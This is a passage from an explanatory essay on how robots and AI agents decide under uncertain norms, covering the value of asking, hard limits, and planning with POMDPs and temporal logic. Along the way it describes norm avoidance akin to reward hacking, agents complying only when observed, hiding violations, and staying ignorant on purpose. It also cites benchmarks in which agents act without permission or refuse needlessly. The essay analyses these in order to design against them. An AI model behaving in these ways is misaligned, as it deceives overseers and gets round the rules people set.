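The robot can also check its own sensor readings. In the first section's example, it was 31% sure that whispering was banned, and it was least sure whether it was inside the reading room. Asking a librarian about the whisper right away would be worth 0.88. If the robot checks its position first, half the time it finds that it is in the corridor, where it can whisper and gain 2. Otherwise, its belief in the ban rises to 62% and asking is worth 0.26. Checking first is therefore worth 1.13 on average, so the robot should do that before asking the librarian, provided that the check itself reduces its gain by less than 0.25.

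### When the answer may be wrong

Librarians make mistakes too. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not talking is forbidden, and the robot does what she says:

value of asking = 0.9 × 2 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × (2 − 50) × p − 0.5 = 1.3 − 6.6p

The robot should now ask only if p is between 1.6% and 20%. If it starts at 31% and she says yes, its belief in the ban falls to 4.8%. That is still above 4%, so the robot should stay silent whatever she says and has no reason to ask her.

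| How often the answer is right | Ask from | Ask up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 60% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 6% |
| Below 63% | Never | Never |

The kind of mistake the librarian makes matters even more than how often she makes mistakes. If she wrongly forbids talking in 10% of the cases where it is permitted, and makes no other mistakes, the robot should ask her whenever the probability that talking is forbidden is between 1.5% and 72%. If she instead wrongly permits talking in 10% of the cases where it is forbidden, the upper limit falls to 22%. An overly strict librarian is therefore nearly as useful as a perfect one, and much more useful than an overly lenient one.

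A second opinion can make up for an unreliable first one. If two librarians are each right 90% of the time and both say the robot may speak, its belief that speaking is forbidden falls from 31% to about 0.6%, and it can speak. This assumes the librarians' mistakes are independent. If both read the same outdated notice, the second answer adds little evidence.

### Worst cases and safe alternatives

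An agent that doesn't trust its probabilities can choose the action that minimises the weight of violations in the worst case, as Engesser and Ciabattoni's agent does. This rule is usable only with a cut-off that excludes far-fetched norms, such as those less than 1% likely. It is most attractive when one possible violation would far outweigh anything the agent could gain.

The cut-off has its own problems. The robot would refuse to speak at a 1% risk whether it was helping one visitor or evacuating the building. It would also ignore ten separate bans that were each 0.9% likely, even though the chance that at least one was in force would be about 9%. If each violation counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss is 4.5, which is more than the benefit of 2.

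*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs neither probabilities nor costs. If an action would be acceptable under every remaining possibility, the agent takes it. If each possibility has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks. If the request is impossible as it stands, the agent suggests the lowest-cost permitted change to the request's requirements.

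In the map room, the robot could show the location of the atlases on its screen, which would be acceptable whether or not talking is banned. If showing the location is worth 1.6 to the visitor, it is better than asking no matter how likely a ban is, and better than speaking if a ban is more than 0.8% likely.

Under Li and colleagues' rule, a robot with no safe alternative would ask about a one-in-a-million ban as readily as a likely one. The cost calculation handles that case better. But looking for a safe alternative first is a good habit that current models could benefit from, since 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 failed decisions in the study came on tasks where it already had enough information to act.

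### Objections to weighing

A cautious agent can always think of another norm that might apply. If the robot imagines 1,000 unrelated bans on answering the visitor and gives each a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one exists is about 9.5%, which is above the 4% threshold. The robot would then stay silent whenever it had nobody to ask.

A robot should estimate the chance that an action is forbidden from how often ordinary actions of that kind turn out to be forbidden, rather than assign probabilities to imaginary norms one at a time. If 2 of its last 1,000 such actions were forbidden, the total probability that the next one is forbidden is about 0.2%. Imagining more bans only divides that total into smaller shares. Navarro makes the related point that legal authorities select the actions they regulate, and nearly everything else, such as moving a finger or choosing a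 holiday destination, is irrelevant to them. Staying silent wouldn't avoid imaginary norms either, because anyone who can imagine a ban on speaking can also imagine a duty to speak.

This reply is weaker for actions that only robots perform, because those actions have no track record. The robot should start with a higher probability that photographing readers' desks is forbidden than that answering a question is.

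A more serious objection is that some prohibitions should not give way just because the benefit of breaking them is large enough. In the calculation, any benefit above 50 would justify speaking even if the robot were certain of the ban. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) makes a similar complaint about training AI systems by reward. It argues that this training turns "Do not do X" into a penalty for doing X if somebody notices. A number can represent how strongly a reason counts, but not which reasons take priority over others. For example, a librarian who keeps a reader's borrowing record confidential would not disclose it just because someone offered a large enough benefit.

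Designers cannot fix this by making the penalty for a violation enormous. With a penalty of one million, a benefit of 2 would not justify even a one-in-400,000 risk of violation, and with an infinite penalty any doubt would stop the robot. The objection therefore holds for some norms, and designers need to keep those norms out of the calculation.

They can, however, avoid the other fault that Baum and colleagues describe, which is counting a violation as harmful only when somebody notices it. If people notice one violation in ten and the robot counts only those, its estimate of the expected harm from a violation falls from 50 to 5. With nobody to ask, it would then speak whenever the probability that speaking is forbidden is below 40%. The 50 should measure the harm to readers, whether or not they complain.

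The 50 is also open to question, because nobody has measured the harm of disturbing a map room. It could be anything from 10 to 500. Anywhere in that range, the robot should answer if a ban is less than 0.1% likely, ask if it is between 6.3% and 75% likely, and stay silent above 75%. The exact value matters only between 0.1% and 6.3%. There the robot should use the average of the possible values instead of the most likely one, because a modest chance of serious harm is enough to justify asking. If 10 and 500 are equally likely, the average is 255 and the robot should start asking when a ban is about 0.2% likely.

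The last objection is that an agent may benefit from not knowing a norm. People usually judge an innocent violation less harshly than a deliberate one, and designers might copy this by penalizing the robot by 3 instead of 50 when it didn't know of the ban. The robot would then do best to speak without asking whenever the chance of a ban, p, was below 50%, because speaking without asking would be worth 2 − 3p and asking first would be worth 1.5 − 2p.

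Designers can remove this incentive by applying the full penalty of 50 regardless of what the robot knew. Before subtracting the value lost by asking, a reliable answer is worth 2 − 2p, which is never less than the value of speaking without asking or of staying silent. The robot then gains nothing from staying ignorant except avoiding the loss from asking. Reviewers can still decide not to blame a robot that asked sensible questions and got a wrong answer, as long as the designers leave that leniency out of the robot's calculation.

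Applying the full penalty for a violation does not help if the library really has no rule, because acting then violates nothing. Asking may prompt a nervous manager to create a ban, so a robot that wanted to go ahead would have a reason not to mention its plans. The remedy is to give the robot a separate duty to consult staff before doing anything new that affects other people.

### How the law treats ignorance

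Criminal law generally doesn't excuse people for not knowing the law. This can be harsh, but, like giving the robot the full penalty, it means nobody gains by choosing not to learn the law.

The exceptions mostly protect people who had no reasonable way of finding out. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles authorities as a convicted felon, because nothing had alerted her to that duty. American law can also excuse someone who reasonably relied on a mistaken official statement of the law. A robot has a similar excuse if it speaks because the head librarian told it that the ban had lapsed.

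The principle of fair notice makes lawmakers partly responsible for making clear what the law forbids. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. By the same reasoning, a library that never published its rule about the map room has a weak case for blaming the robot's operator. But the readers are disturbed just as much whether or not the rule is in the handbook, so fair notice is a reason to blame the operator less, but not to lower the 50 assigned to the disturbance.

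Much of the law uses deliberately loose standards, such as "reasonable care". Economists have recognised since Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about a standard can make people either too careful or not careful enough. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper by the same researchers, explains why, using the example of a railway whose trains give off sparks that can set fire to nearby fields.

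The railway chooses a level of risk, x. A higher x brings it a larger benefit B(x), because it can run more trains or spend less on preventing sparks, but it also causes more expected harm L(x). The railway pays for the harm only if a court decides that x was above the permitted level, which the railway doesn't know in advance. If F(x) is the probability that x is too high, the railway's expected gain is:

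B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Let x* be the level that is best for everyone together, where B(x) − L(x) is greatest. Starting from x*, the effect of slightly more risk on the railway's gain is:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

Here L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. The first part of the formula represents the railway's incentive to take more risk, because it may escape liability and so doesn't bear all the extra harm. The second part represents its incentive to take less risk, because reducing the risk makes it less likely that the railway will have to pay for the harm at all. The railway takes too much risk if the first part is larger and too little if the second is.

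For an example of both results, suppose that B(x) = 20x − x² and L(x) = x², so that x* is 5. If the permitted level is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6, the railway does best by choosing about 4.4, which is too careful. If it could equally be anywhere between 1 and 9, the railway does best by choosing about 5.3, which is not careful enough. The results differ because a small reduction in x greatly lowers the chance of liability when uncertainty is slight, but hardly lowers it when uncertainty is great.

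Penalties therefore need adjusting, and a traditional recommendation is to divide them by the probability of punishment. That probability is 50% at x* in both examples, so this rule would double the damages. Calfee and Craswell's formula instead multiplies the damages by 0.57 in the first example and by 1.23 in the second. The traditional rule is correct for a fixed fine when people have only two options, such as whether to commit murder.

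The robot either answers the visitor or doesn't, but if it answers, it can do so at any volume. If designers penalize it 50 for being even slightly too loud, and it is unsure where the limit is, it may whisper too quietly for the visitor to hear. Calfee and Craswell also consider a penalty that covers only the harm beyond the permitted level. This removes the incentive to be too careful but leaves the incentive to be careless, so the robot would tend to speak a little too loudly. Designers can avoid both distortions by penalizing the disturbance itself at every volume. A court could do the same only by holding the railway liable for every fire.

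Experience in law also supports making rules clear and easy to ask about. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large companies will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A company facing uncertainty can slightly adjust how careful it is, but this recovers little of what it loses from the greater chance that a regulator will object.

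*Probabilistic Compliance* likewise argues that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliance and larger private gains, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. An adviser can help a client obey the law or get as close to its limits as possible. A robot could use a librarian in either way. It could ask "May I answer a visitor in here?" to learn the rule, or "How loud can I be before anyone complains?" mostly to learn how far it can go.

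### Hard limits for clear prohibitions

A mixed rule can protect the most serious norms without stopping the agent every time it is in doubt. The library lists a few actions that no benefit can justify, such as showing one visitor another's borrowing record, and the designers make the robot unable to take them. When any other action might be forbidden, the robot looks for an alternative that no plausible norm forbids. If it finds none, it acts, asks or refrains according to the thresholds.

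Baum and colleagues also recommend making violations impossible. They argue that training can only reward behaviour that somebody scores, so an agent that always complies and one that complies only when it expects to be observed can receive identical scores. Giving the agent written rules does not remove the problem, because training also determines how it responds to them. The software that controls the borrowing records should therefore enforce the limit on them, so that the robot's judgement cannot affect it. This only works for violations that software can detect. For example, a database can withhold a record, but it cannot stop the robot from repeating something it overheard.

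If a hard limit applies only once the robot is 99% sure that an action is on the list of prohibitions, an action that is 98% likely to be on it could still go ahead. The robot would weigh the action's benefit against its expected loss, and a benefit of 60 would outweigh an expected loss of 49. The robot should therefore have to ask whenever it is unsure whether an action is on the list, however large the benefit.

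A robot should not be the only judge of which prohibitions are clear, because an agent that gains from an action has a reason to find the rule against that action ambiguous. The designers can settle most cases in advance, and a separate program can check the rest.

Hard limits can also be wrong, like the care robot's original ban on calling for help without the user's agreement. The list should therefore be specific, the people who write it should test it against emergencies, and someone on duty should be able to lift a limit. The list should also be short, because a long one would have all the faults of default prohibition.

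With these safeguards, the mixed rule is the best option for a robot that works among the public. The robot can still use the two defaults as shortcuts when the calculation would nearly always give the same result. It can assume that it may turn left in a corridor, because a ban is far less than 1% likely and stopping to work this out every time would be a nuisance. It can assume that it may not open the archive without express permission, because a mistake could do serious harm and asking staff takes little effort. For one-off actions between these extremes, such as answering a question in the map room, the estimate is worth making. If the robot will repeat an action hundreds of times, even a small risk on each occasion adds up, and the thresholds for a single choice allow too much risk.

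## Planning many steps under uncertain norms

To fetch an atlas, the library robot may have to cross three rooms, open two doors and speak to a reader, and it may be unsure of the norms at every step. The total risk of breaking a norm during the task depends on whether these uncertainties are connected.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of being forbidden. If these chances are independent, the chance that every step is permitted is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 33%. But all the steps may depend on the same uncertain norm, as when the robot photographs 20 desks in a library that may have banned photographs. Then either every step is forbidden or none is, and the chance of at least one violation is 2%.

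The expected number of violations is 0.4 whether the doubts are independent or shared. Independent doubts usually lead to no violation or one, while a shared doubt leads to none 98% of the time and 20 the other 2% of the time.

What the robot should minimise depends on how the harm builds up. If each photograph upsets another reader, it should minimise the expected number of violations, and the two tasks are equally bad. If the first violation does nearly all the damage, as when a robot reveals a secret and then repeats it, the chance of at least one violation matters more, and the task with independent doubts is far worse.

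What a robot should ask also depends on how its doubts are connected. With the previous section's values, a permitted step brings a benefit of 2 and a violation brings a loss of 50, so avoiding a forbidden step prevents a net loss of 48. A reliable answer about one independent doubt is worth 0.02 × 48, or 0.96. An answer about the shared norm is worth 19.2, which is 20 times as much, because it covers every step. A robot with a long task should look for doubts that its steps share and ask about those before it starts.

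The figure of 0.4 also assumes that the robot carries on even if somebody objects. If somebody objects to half of all violations and the robot stops at the first objection, the shared ban leads to about two violations instead of 20, and the expected number falls to 0.04. With independent doubts, an objection to one step is no evidence about the others, so the expected number stays at 0.4.

Many planners ignore these connections. According to *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (2019), earlier planners assumed that risks at different points were independent or used approximations such as Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate chances. For the 20 steps, that sum is 40%, which is a little too high if the doubts are independent and 20 times too high if they are shared. If they are shared, a planner with a limit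 of 10% would reject a task whose real risk is 2%.

### The norm as a hidden part of the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task in which actions have uncertain results. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a starting state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Most versions add a reward for each step. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

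In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. The library robot can see where it is but not which norms are in force. *NormGym* describes its café this way, with a state made up of a visible part s and a hidden norm n.

After each observation, the robot updates its belief b by Bayes' theorem. The value of being in state s with belief b is then:

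V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − c × b(a is forbidden) + expected V(s′, b′) ]

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the penalty for a violation, and b(a is forbidden) is the robot's degree of belief that action a is forbidden in state s. The last term averages over everything the robot might see next, and b′ is its belief after seeing it. Because of this term, an action can be worth taking only for the evidence it provides.

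Suppose the robot has to take a trolley of books to the stacks. The reading room route takes two minutes and the corridor takes eight. The robot is 20% sure that the library bans trolleys from the reading room, and its designers treat a violation as being as bad as a 50-minute delay. Halfway along the reading room route, a notice at the room's door states whether trolleys are allowed. If they aren't, the robot has to spend a minute going back and then take the corridor.

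| Plan | Minutes if trolleys are allowed | Minutes if they are banned | Average cost, including violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go straight through the reading room | 2 | 2, plus a violation | 12 |
| Go to the door, read the notice, then decide | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |

A robot that can change its route along the way should set off towards the reading room, because the first minute of that route breaks no norm and leads to the evidence. If it had to commit to a route at the start, it would choose the corridor instead.

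The detour is less useful when the evidence is weaker. If the library posts notices for only half its bans, finding no notice lowers the robot's belief in the ban from 20% to 11%. The robot would then go through, and the plan's average cost would be 7.8, hardly better than the corridor. But evidence is worth more to a robot that will use it again. Ten deliveries take 80 minutes along the corridor but an average of 32 for a robot that knows the rule, so finding out the rule saves time on average if it takes less than 48 minutes.

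Researchers on AI assistants study a related problem called an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes as a game in which a user and an assistant share a reward function, but the assistant is initially uncertain what it is. The essay *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals* notes that such an assistant has an incentive to ask questions only as they become relevant and to keep its options open for later feedback. The trolley plan does both, since the robot checks the rule only when it is about to matter and while the corridor is still available.

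Planning gets harder as the number of uncertain norms grows. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because finding the best actions under uncertainty is hard. If a robot is unsure whether each of twenty independent norms applies, its belief has to cover 2²⁰ possible norm sets, or about a million.

### Conflicting norms in temporal logic

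Expressing a norm about a sequence of actions requires a language that can describe time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for "at the next step" (X), "at some future step" (F), "at every future step" (G) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. "Never enter the reading room with a trolley" is written as G ¬(in reading room and pushing trolley).

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses LTL to plan when an agent cannot obey all its norms. Software first turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the past events relevant to the norm. The planner runs these automata alongside the MDP, and an existing method then finds the policy most likely to satisfy every norm. But if the norms conflict so that no policy can satisfy them all, every policy has a probability of zero, and the method ranks a policy that leads to a minor violation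 the same as one that leads to a disastrous violation.

In this solution, each norm has a weight, and at every step the agent either keeps or suspends the norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds the norm's weight to the total penalty. Later penalties count slightly less, because the planner multiplies them by 0.99 for each step of delay. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so it suspends less important norms and does so as briefly as possible.

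Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), do not get damaged (200), and do not injure people or let them come to harm (40,000).

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost of this choice | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person keeps making messes and the battery runs down | Cleans, and stops now and then to recharge | Not reported | Never cleaning again once the battery is empty |
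| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Waits | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it |
| Broken glass could injure the person, whom the robot cannot warn | Vacuums the glass and damages itself | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it for one step |
| The robot can warn the person about the glass, but will probably interrupt a phone call | Interrupts, then leaves the glass there | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it |

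These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on how much less later violations count. Nearly all of its penalty comes from leaving the floor dirty forever, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If later penalties shrank by a factor of 0.995 per step instead of 0.99, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though no norm or weight had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

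The four scenarios are a proof of concept and do not show that people would agree with the weights. The method also slows quickly as norms are added, because each new norm doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend them at each step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give about a million.

### What uncertain norms add

Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent knows its norms, their weights and the transition probabilities. Related work often relaxes only the last assumption. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers planning in a world whose behaviour is uncertain, sometimes without known probabilities, but the formula the plan must satisfy is still fixed. The planner could allow for uncertainty about whether a door is locked, but not about whether the robot is permitted to open it.

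The simplest addition is a probability for each norm. If the robot is 30% sure that a ban with a weight of 10 applies, the planner can add a penalty of 3 for each step that would break it. This gives the right expected penalty for a plan that never changes, but it treats the 30% as permanent. To plan the visit to the notice board, the robot also needs to know how likely each observation is under each norm, and the planner's state has to include the robot's current belief. The robot's records should also separate suspending a known norm, which is a deliberate violation that needs a justification, from acting under a doubtful one, which may not be a violation.

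*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) gives the planner a probability distribution over linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. In the paper's example, a robot learns to set a dinner table by watching a teacher. If the teacher always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, the order may be a social convention or a coincidence, and the robot should account for both possibilities.

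Shah and colleagues define four ways for a robot to obey a probability distribution over formulas. It can satisfy the most likely formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, or maximise the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus that of the formulas it breaks, which they call minimum regret. It can also apply minimum regret to only the most likely formulas, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a target such as 95%.

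In one example, a robot must visit place 2 and avoid a threat, and there is a 30% chance that it must visit place 1 first. A robot that follows only the most likely formula has no reason to visit place 1. Under minimum regret, visiting both places in order scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, while skipping place 1 scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot visits place 1 before place 2.

Dropping unlikely formulas saves computing time, but it can discard a norm that matters. With a target of 95%, the planner could drop a 4% possibility that a corridor is a fire exit that the robot must keep clear. The scores don't measure how serious a violation would be, so nothing would restore that possibility. The distribution also stays fixed while the robot works, so a person's frown halfway through the task would not change the plan.

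### Four ways to build the plan

The robot's designers can handle the remaining doubt in four main ways, which lead to different choices in the trolley task. In the first three rows of the table, the robot has to choose its whole route before it leaves.

| Way of planning | Rule | What the robot does with the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid every doubtful step | Take only steps that are known to be permitted | Takes the corridor (8 minutes) |
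| Limit the total probability of violation | Find the fastest plan within a limit, here 25% | Goes straight through the reading room (2 minutes, with a 20% chance of a violation) |
| Penalise expected violations | Minimise minutes plus 50 for each expected violation | Takes the corridor, because the reading room counts as 12 |
| Branch on what is learned | Choose later steps in the light of new evidence | Reads the notice and then decides (3.6 minutes on average) |

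**Forbidding every doubtful step** can leave a robot with no way to do its task. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch. Getting there may involve dirtying a carpet, moving boxes or opening doors, and nobody has told the robot whether it may do these things. Their robot treats all these changes as forbidden until the user permits them, but they acknowledge that no plan may then exist, or only a needlessly slow one.

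The robot can escape by asking the user about some of the changes. It doesn't need to ask about one box and one door, because no plan it would choose involves them, whatever the user allowed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, considers two routes that share one doubtful change, which has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Each route also needs a change of its own, which has a 60% chance of being acceptable. If the robot asks about the shared change first, a "no" rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average to find a safe route or show that none exists. If it starts with the changes most likely to be acceptable, it needs 2.24 questions on average.

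**Limiting the total probability** avoids this paralysis. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds the best plan within a risk limit in a partially observable task, and discards branches as soon as they are clearly too risky. The limit makes planning harder because all the steps share one risk allowance. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that the best action in a given state then depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the plan.

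A limit on the chance of any violation works poorly when violations differ in number or seriousness. A 5% limit allows the robot to photograph 20 desks under a single norm that has a 2% chance of prohibiting the photographs. It rules out three steps that each have an independent 2% chance of violating a norm, because the chance of at least one violation is 5.9%. Yet the expected number of violations is 0.4 for the photographs and only 0.06 for the three steps. The limit also gives the robot no reason to stay well below it, so the robot might accept the full 5% risk to save one minute.

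**Penalising expected violations** handles both cases better, but a planner can lower the penalty without respecting the norm. Suppose the library forbids vacuuming in the reading room while readers are present. A robot could announce closing time an hour early, wait for the readers to leave, and vacuum the empty room without penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. One remedy is to judge the robot's conduct against what would have happened if it had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes this "inaction" baseline as a common way to measure unwanted side effects. Without the false announcement, the readers would still have been there, so the penalty would apply.

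**Branching on what is learned** depends on the robot's model of the evidence. Suppose there is no notice, and the robot expects readers to object half the time if trolleys are banned. If it will make a hundred deliveries, the best plan may be to deliberately risk a violation by pushing the trolley through the reading room once to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, its belief in the ban falls from 20% to 11%, and the reading room is now the better route even for a single trip. After four such trips, the belief is below 2%. But if the ban exists and readers complain to the manager instead of to the robot, the robot will break the rule a hundred times, becoming more confident each time that the trolley is allowed.

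Designers can combine branching with any of the other three approaches, as Santana and colleagues do with a limit on risk. The best combination for the library robot is a branching plan that penalises expected violations according to their seriousness and rules out deliberately testing a norm unless staff agree. The hard limits from the previous section stay separate from these penalties. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* distinguishes constraints that hold only on average from those that must always hold, and the confidentiality of borrowing records must always hold.

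### Reversible steps first

A robot may get new evidence about a norm at any time, so it should generally leave steps that are both doubtful and irreversible until last. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests a simple case in which an agent has to get past a box and risks pushing it somewhere it cannot be moved back from. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects such side effects with uncertainty about the goal. An agent that is unsure what people want should preserve its ability to pursue whatever the goal turns out to be.

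If the library asks the robot to clear 200 damaged books, it can move them to a storeroom before it sends any for recycling. A librarian who objects that some are rare can then retrieve those books. But if the library forbids recycling altogether, moving the books may be wasted work. The robot should therefore ask about recycling before it moves any books, even though recycling is the last step.

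This ordering matters most for robots that learn by trying things out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that many learning methods assume the agent can eventually get back to any state from any other. Most physical systems would break before such a method had explored enough. With norms, even undoing a physical change does not undo the violation. If the robot breaks a norm by photographing a reader's desk, deleting the photograph does not change the fact that it broke the norm.

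### When waiting breaks a norm

A cautious plan often begins by waiting for an answer, but the robot may have an obligation with a deadline. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) uses operators that can express such deadlines. The operator ◇ with an interval means that something must hold at some time within the interval, and □ means that it must hold throughout. If the robot has ten minutes to warn readers that the library is closing, the norm is ◇[0, 10] warned.

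Suppose the robot isn't sure whether it may use the loudspeaker, so it messages the manager. It has a 20% chance of getting a reply in each minute. The announcement takes two minutes, so if the robot has ten minutes in total, it can wait eight for a reply. The chance that none comes in that time is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The robot needs to decide in advance what to do in that case, perhaps going from table to table with the announcement on its screen. If that takes six minutes, it can wait only four for a reply, and the chance of not getting one rises to 41%.

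Designers should give every obligation a deadline. Shah and colleagues distinguish between formulas whose violation can be proved from a finite record and formulas whose satisfaction can be. A ban on talking is the first kind, because one remark breaks it. "Return the trolley eventually" is the second kind, because returning the trolley satisfies it but no finite delay breaks it. A robot with that norm could put the task off forever without a violation appearing in any log.

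### Replanning when a norm changes

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does its main calculation once, before the agent acts. The resulting policy covers every state the agent might reach, so the agent doesn't need a new plan when an action has an unlucky outcome. But a new norm needs its own automaton, and the planner has to recalculate the policy with that automaton included.

How often the robot should check for changes in norms depends on the length of the task. The earlier section on norm change assumed that a norm has a 3% chance of changing each month. At that rate, the chance of a change is about 0.004% during a one-hour delivery and 17% during a six-month stocktake. The robot can therefore rely on official notices during a delivery, but its plan for the stocktake should include regular checks.

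The new plan has to start from the robot's present position and take account of what the robot has already done. Suppose the robot moves a map at eleven without signing it out, and at noon the library introduces a rule that staff must sign a map out before moving it. If the software runs the morning's log through the new automaton, it will report a violation that did not happen, so it should start that automaton at noon unless the library has backdated the rule. The automata for unchanged norms should keep their current states, or the robot will lose the record of duties it took on that morning, such as a promise to bring a reader an atlas.

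A planner that knows about a change in advance can also exploit it. If a ban on photographing desks starts on 1 April, the fastest lawful plan may be to photograph every desk on 31 March. The robot would break no norm, but readers might reasonably think it had ignored the reason for the ban, so it should check with staff before photographing the desks early.

### Repair after a violation

A simple planner may give a robot no reason to keep following a norm it has already broken. In ordinary LTL, a single remark makes "never talk in the reading room" false for the whole task, and further remarks don't change that. A limit on the chance of at least one violation has the same weakness, since that chance is already 100% after the first remark. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method avoids this because it penalizes the robot for each step on which it suspends the norm, and the automaton then continues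 from where it stopped. Speaking again adds to the penalty, so the robot still has a reason to stop talking.

The robot should next work out which of its remaining steps depend on the same norm. If a reader objects to the first of 20 photographs, the robot should apologise and then cancel or check the other 19.

Some violations also create new duties, such as deleting the photograph and telling staff within ten minutes. Designers can write these duties as norms whose time limits start when the violation occurs. The penalty for the violation should remain even after the agent carries out these duties. Otherwise, the planner will treat further violations as acceptable as long as the agent repairs them promptly.

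The penalties must also give the planner a reason to report its violations. If the planner counts the full penalty for a violation whether or not anyone notices it, as recommended in the previous section, hiding the violation does not reduce the total penalty. Even a small extra penalty for missing the reporting deadline is then enough to make telling staff the better plan.

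## When AI agents ask before acting

Much of the advice in the last few sections depends on the robot asking staff a question at the right moment. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether agents built on language models ask the right questions. Some found that agents acted without permission, while others found that agents asked for information they didn't need.

### Permission, information and refusal

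An agent may ask because it lacks a fact, such as which of two atlases a reader wants, or because it knows what it would do but needs permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) therefore distinguishes four responses, shown here with examples from the library.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent has the permission and the facts it needs. | A reader asks the robot to bring a particular atlas from the open shelves. |
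| Ask for permission | The action is clear and possible, but somebody should approve it first. | To clear a desk, the robot would have to throw away a reader's loose notes. |
| Ask for a fact | The agent cannot carry out the task without a fact that it lacks. | A reader asks for "the road atlas", and the library has two. |
| Refuse | The action is wrong for another reason, such as the harm it would do. | A visitor asks what another visitor has borrowed. |

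Who can answer depends on why the robot is asking. Anyone who knows the collection can tell it where an atlas is, but only someone with authority over the notes can let it throw them away. A passing visitor who says that nobody will mind can't give that permission.

People without authority can be persuasive, so researchers test how agents respond to them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under 14 kinds of pressure. In one, someone without authority describes an unauthorised action as reasonable, urgent or kind. In another, the agent finds a forged approval. *SudoBench* has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should follow it in one and refuse it in the other, depending on whether the user or the source of the request is authorised.

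Models seem to recognise a missing fact more easily than missing permission. Pochampally wrote 12 scenarios that plainly leave out a necessary fact, and ten models chose to ask for it in all 600 trials. They were less consistent about permission. Two models classified the reasons three others gave for their decisions, and both judged that 41 of 146 refusals were really about missing permission. This matters because a user can grant a request for permission but may take a refusal as final.

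### What a useful question contains

A question is useful only if its answer could change what the agent does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four people choosing an apartment. The four want to avoid anyone's last choice if they can, so they compare each apartment's lowest ranking and pick the apartment where that ranking is highest. They choose Apartment 1 because nobody ranks it below third and every other apartment is somebody's last choice.

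Suppose the agent doesn't know whether one resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it without asking. But if the agent doesn't know whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it has to ask, because her answer decides which one wins. In both cases the agent is missing one of the same resident's preferences, so it can't decide whether to ask just from the fact that a preference is missing.

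A useful question is also one whose likely answer tells the agent what to do. Pochampally gave models tasks to carry out with tools and, whenever an attempt ended with a request to the user, replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 75% of requests that also asked for a fact, 65% of those that offered alternatives, and 33% of those that asked about timing. If the robot asks "Shall I clear the desk now or wait until closing?" and a busy librarian says "Yes", the robot still doesn't know which to do.

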